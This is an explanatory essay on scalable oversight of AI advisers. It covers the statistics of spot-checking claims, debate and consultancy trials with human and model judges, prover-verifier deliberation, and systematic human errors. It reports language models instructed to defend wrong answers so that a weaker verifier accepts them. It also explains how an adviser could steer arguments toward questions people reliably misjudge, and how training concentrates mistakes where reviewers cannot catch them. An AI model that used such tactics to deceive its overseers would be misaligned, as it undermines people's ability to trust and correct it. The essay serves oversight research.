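A much more careful checker runs into the same difficulty. Suppose that a timetable has 50 requirements and that the organiser never misses a real conflict when she checks the right requirement. However, 1% of the time she reports a conflict where there is none. Assume that these false alarms are independent. If exactly one requirement fails and she draws requirements at random, with repeats allowed, she needs 149 draws for a 95% chance of finding it. That is nearly three times as many checks as reading the whole list, and it gives her 149 chances to reject a sound timetable by mistake:

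| What she is looking for | Method | Checks | Chance of rejecting a bad timetable | Chance that a sound one survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One conflict | Random draws | 149 | at least 95% | 22% |
| One conflict | Reading the list once | 50 | 100% | 61% |
| Conflicts in a tenth of the requirements | Random draws | 29 | at least 95% | 75% |

Claims that can only be false in many places at once save time. The last row shows that they also give the organiser fewer chances to reject a true claim.

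She could also repeat any comparison that fails, and reject the timetable only if it fails again. If her slips are independent, she will get both comparisons wrong for a sound requirement only once in 10,000 checks, and a sound timetable will pass all 149 draws 98.5% of the time. The protocol of Zhang and colleagues stops at the first failed check, but she could count a comparison and its repeat as one check.

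### Dividing a fixed amount of effort

Smaller checks are easier to get right, but a person who does more of them has less attention for each. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with an adviser's claim about the product of two 20-by-20 tables of numbers. Their target is for the person to accept a wrong product at most 5% of the time and a correct one at least 90% of the time.

In the example, a person who multiplies the tables directly gets the right answer 93.8% of the time, so the bound on accepting a false product is 6.2%, which is above the target. If she spends the same effort on five rounds of Freivalds' check, the bound falls to 3.3%, and she accepts a true product at least 91.1% of the time. Only five rounds meet both targets, because with fewer the bound on accepting a false product is too high, and with more she may reject a true product too often.

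These percentages come from a formula that Zhang and colleagues chose for illustration, not from observing people. If direct multiplication is half as demanding as they assume, it also meets both targets: people accept a false product at most 3.4% of the time and a true one at least 96.6% of the time. The example shows that splitting up a check can help. Whether it does depends on how hard people find each version, which the team hasn't tested.

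### Trials with human judges

Existing trials with people use free-form questioning, where the chance that any given check will expose a lie is unknown. They measure how often the judge reaches the right answer.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked human judges to choose between a right and a wrong answer to questions about science-fiction stories they hadn't read. In a debate, two advisers who had read the story each defended one of the answers. In a *consultancy*, the judge questioned a single adviser, whom the experimenters assigned to defend the wrong answer half the time. Advisers could support their arguments with short quotations from the story, which the software confirmed were genuine. Some advisers were people, many from a university debating team, and the others were copies of GPT-4.

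Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of question with language models as advisers, and compared human judges with model judges. The judges' accuracy in the two trials was:

| Trial | Advisers | Judges | One adviser | Two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 74% | 84% |
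| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Models | 54% | 76% |

Adding an opponent helped judges considerably in three of the four comparisons. The exception probably reflects how poor GPT-4 was at lying in 2023. Judges reached the right answer 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended the wrong one, but when they questioned a single skilled human liar, they were deceived about 40% of the time. That rate, called the soundness error in interactive proofs, is far too high for anyone who needs to rely on the answer.

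The mistakes also differed between consultancies and debates. In just over half of the wrong verdicts after human consultancies, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence from a dishonest adviser. In debates, the most common problem was that the honest debater left out important evidence, which happened in 46% of wrong verdicts. Judges overlooked a clear argument in 38%, and in 25% they stopped after a single round, before the debaters could answer each other's opening statements. Each percentage is based on only about 25 wrong verdicts, and one verdict could have several causes.

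Khan and colleagues also compared fixed debates with debates in which human judges could question both sides after every round, and found identical accuracy. This surprised them, since questions should let a judge direct the debate towards whatever she is unsure about. Perhaps each debater's opponent already raises most of the points she would have asked about.

Both trials depended on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to tell. The main difference between the advisers and the judges was that the advisers had read the text, so the results may not apply to advisers that reason better than the judge.

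*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested judges who already had opinions on the subject, unlike judges of a science-fiction story, who have no reason to favour either answer at the start. The judges held mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and assessed factual claims in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Both groups were more accurate with debate, although judges with mainstream views benefited more. Among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20.0% in consultancies and 9.9% in debates. Questioning a single adviser could therefore leave a person more certain of a mistaken belief she already held.

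Human judges may also perform better in such experiments than they would in practice. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show people successfully overseeing AI systems with simple protocols, and found that some of that success probably came from people knowing things the models didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve, so success with an older model is weak evidence that people could check a much more knowledgeable one.

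### Trials in which models judge models

Model judges are much cheaper than people, so researchers can test more tasks with them. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that debate beat consultancy for model judges too, but noted that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat when the adviser must argue for the wrong answer half the time. A real adviser would usually be right more than half the time.

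The study therefore also let the adviser choose which answer to defend. Judges accepted the adviser's choice less often when an opponent was present. They rejected more of its wrong answers, but also slightly more of its correct ones.

Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, returned to a single adviser. In their method, *prover-verifier deliberation*, one language model answers a multiple-choice question and breaks its argument into three to five smaller claims. A second model accepts the argument, rejects it or challenges its weakest claim. An answer counts as accepted if the second model accepts it and the first has never changed it. No people took part. On the two tests that Zhang and colleagues also used, accepted answers and the rest were correct this often:

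| Test | Adviser and verifier | Accepted answers | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 31.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 15.2% | 22.3% |

For Sonnet and Haiku on GPQA Diamond, the accepted answers were also much more accurate than the rest, but reports differ on how accurate they were. Sedoc and colleagues report that 84.2% were correct, while Zhang and colleagues, who draw on the same project's records, report 93.5%.

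In the last row of the table, the accepted answers were less accurate than the others. Sedoc and colleagues think that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate at all. This is plausible, but the reversal is uncertain because the margin of error just includes zero difference. They also describe the collapse of the gap as a warning that the verifier doesn't know enough to judge the answers, and say that this warning is available without knowing any correct answers. That can't be right as stated because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, calculating the gap requires knowing which answers were correct. A user with a question that nobody can answer therefore wouldn't see the warning.

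Deliberation caught some errors that repeated sampling missed. When Sedoc and colleagues asked Sonnet each GPQA question eight times, all eight answers agreed on 142 questions, and 12 of those agreed answers were wrong. When deliberation required at least one challenge, Haiku's questioning kept eight of the 12 wrong answers off the accepted list, but it also kept off 27 of the 130 correct ones.

Sedoc and colleagues assume that the adviser defends the answer it thinks best. Zhang and colleagues dropped that assumption by telling Sonnet the correct answer to each GPQA question and instructing it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 6% of these false answers, or 9% when the researchers also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence. Haiku accepted 15% of Sonnet's honest mistakes, but the rates aren't directly comparable because the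 honest mistakes were on questions that Sonnet found hard, whereas the lies covered the whole test. We can also learn little from two sets of instructions about what an adviser could do if its training had rewarded it for deceiving this particular verifier.

### Mistakes that repetition can't remove

Suppose an organiser gets 10% of her comparisons wrong because her attention wanders. If five people like her check each requirement and the majority decides, the error rate falls to about 0.9%, provided their lapses are independent.

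Now suppose she is wrong about 10% of the requirements because they involve speakers joining from another time zone, and she compares the printed hours without converting them. She will make the same mistake each time she checks these requirements, and so will any colleague with the same habit. An auditor who tested her on random requirements would find that she was right about 90% of them in both cases. But an adviser that knew her habit could put a conflict among the remote speakers, where she would never find it.

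The theorem of Zhang and colleagues still holds here, because it requires c to be a valid bound at every point in the conversation and against every adviser, including one that gives accurate replies but arranges them to be hard to check. For the remote speakers, c is zero, so passed checks shouldn't raise the score at all. Usually only an average success rate can be measured, and an average of 90% doesn't establish that c is 0.9.

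The adviser doesn't need to know about the organiser's habit for this to happen. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimising AI systems concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose that an adviser makes 1,000 kinds of mistake, and that a reviewer has a 95% chance of catching each of 900 and a 20% chance of catching each of the other 100. At first, she can expect to catch 87.5% of them. If training removes every kind that she catches, about 125 remain, mostly the ones that are hard to catch, and she can expect to catch only 47% of those. After another round of training, she can expect to catch about 23% of what remains, even though her skill hasn't changed.

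Khan and colleagues found a similar effect of optimisation in their trial. They had advisers produce several versions of each argument and used another model to select the most persuasive. This made model judges less accurate when there was one adviser, because arguments for wrong answers improved more than arguments for right ones, but more accurate when there were two opposed advisers. An opponent can also exploit a judge's weaknesses, but it has a reason to point out the adviser's tricks, such as a missing time zone. Debate doesn't remove the problem, however. Michael and colleagues found that in 29% of the wrong verdicts after human debates, the dishonest side had exploited a false intuition held by the judge.

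An opponent can correct the organiser because there is a fact about when each speaker is free, and a program could convert the times for her. A person whose judgment is itself the standard is harder to correct, as when a protocol treats a lawyer's opinion as the final word on a clause. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, models such a person as an oracle that gives each possible answer to a question with some probability. If the most likely answer is right, a procedure can find it by asking enough times, but if the person is systematically wrong, asking again only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

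Debate, as in the safety case by Buhl and colleagues, only approximates what people would conclude if they judged every sub-claim. Irving points out that if biased people would reach a dangerous conclusion even after judging every sub-claim, a perfect debate would lead to it too.

Robust computations can tolerate some systematic error. If changing 2% of a clerk's judgments couldn't reverse the result of a vote, the result is still correct when the clerk always misreads 1% of the letters and the adviser misreports another 1%. This works because the procedure fixes which letters count. In a debate, however, the adviser chooses how to split its claim, so it can steer the argument towards the few questions that people reliably get wrong. Irving thinks some protocols could resist particular kinds of systematic error, but he considers it a big problem that needs more work. He is concerned, for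 example, about using AI systems to do safety research, because the people who judge the results tend to be optimistic about new safety methods.
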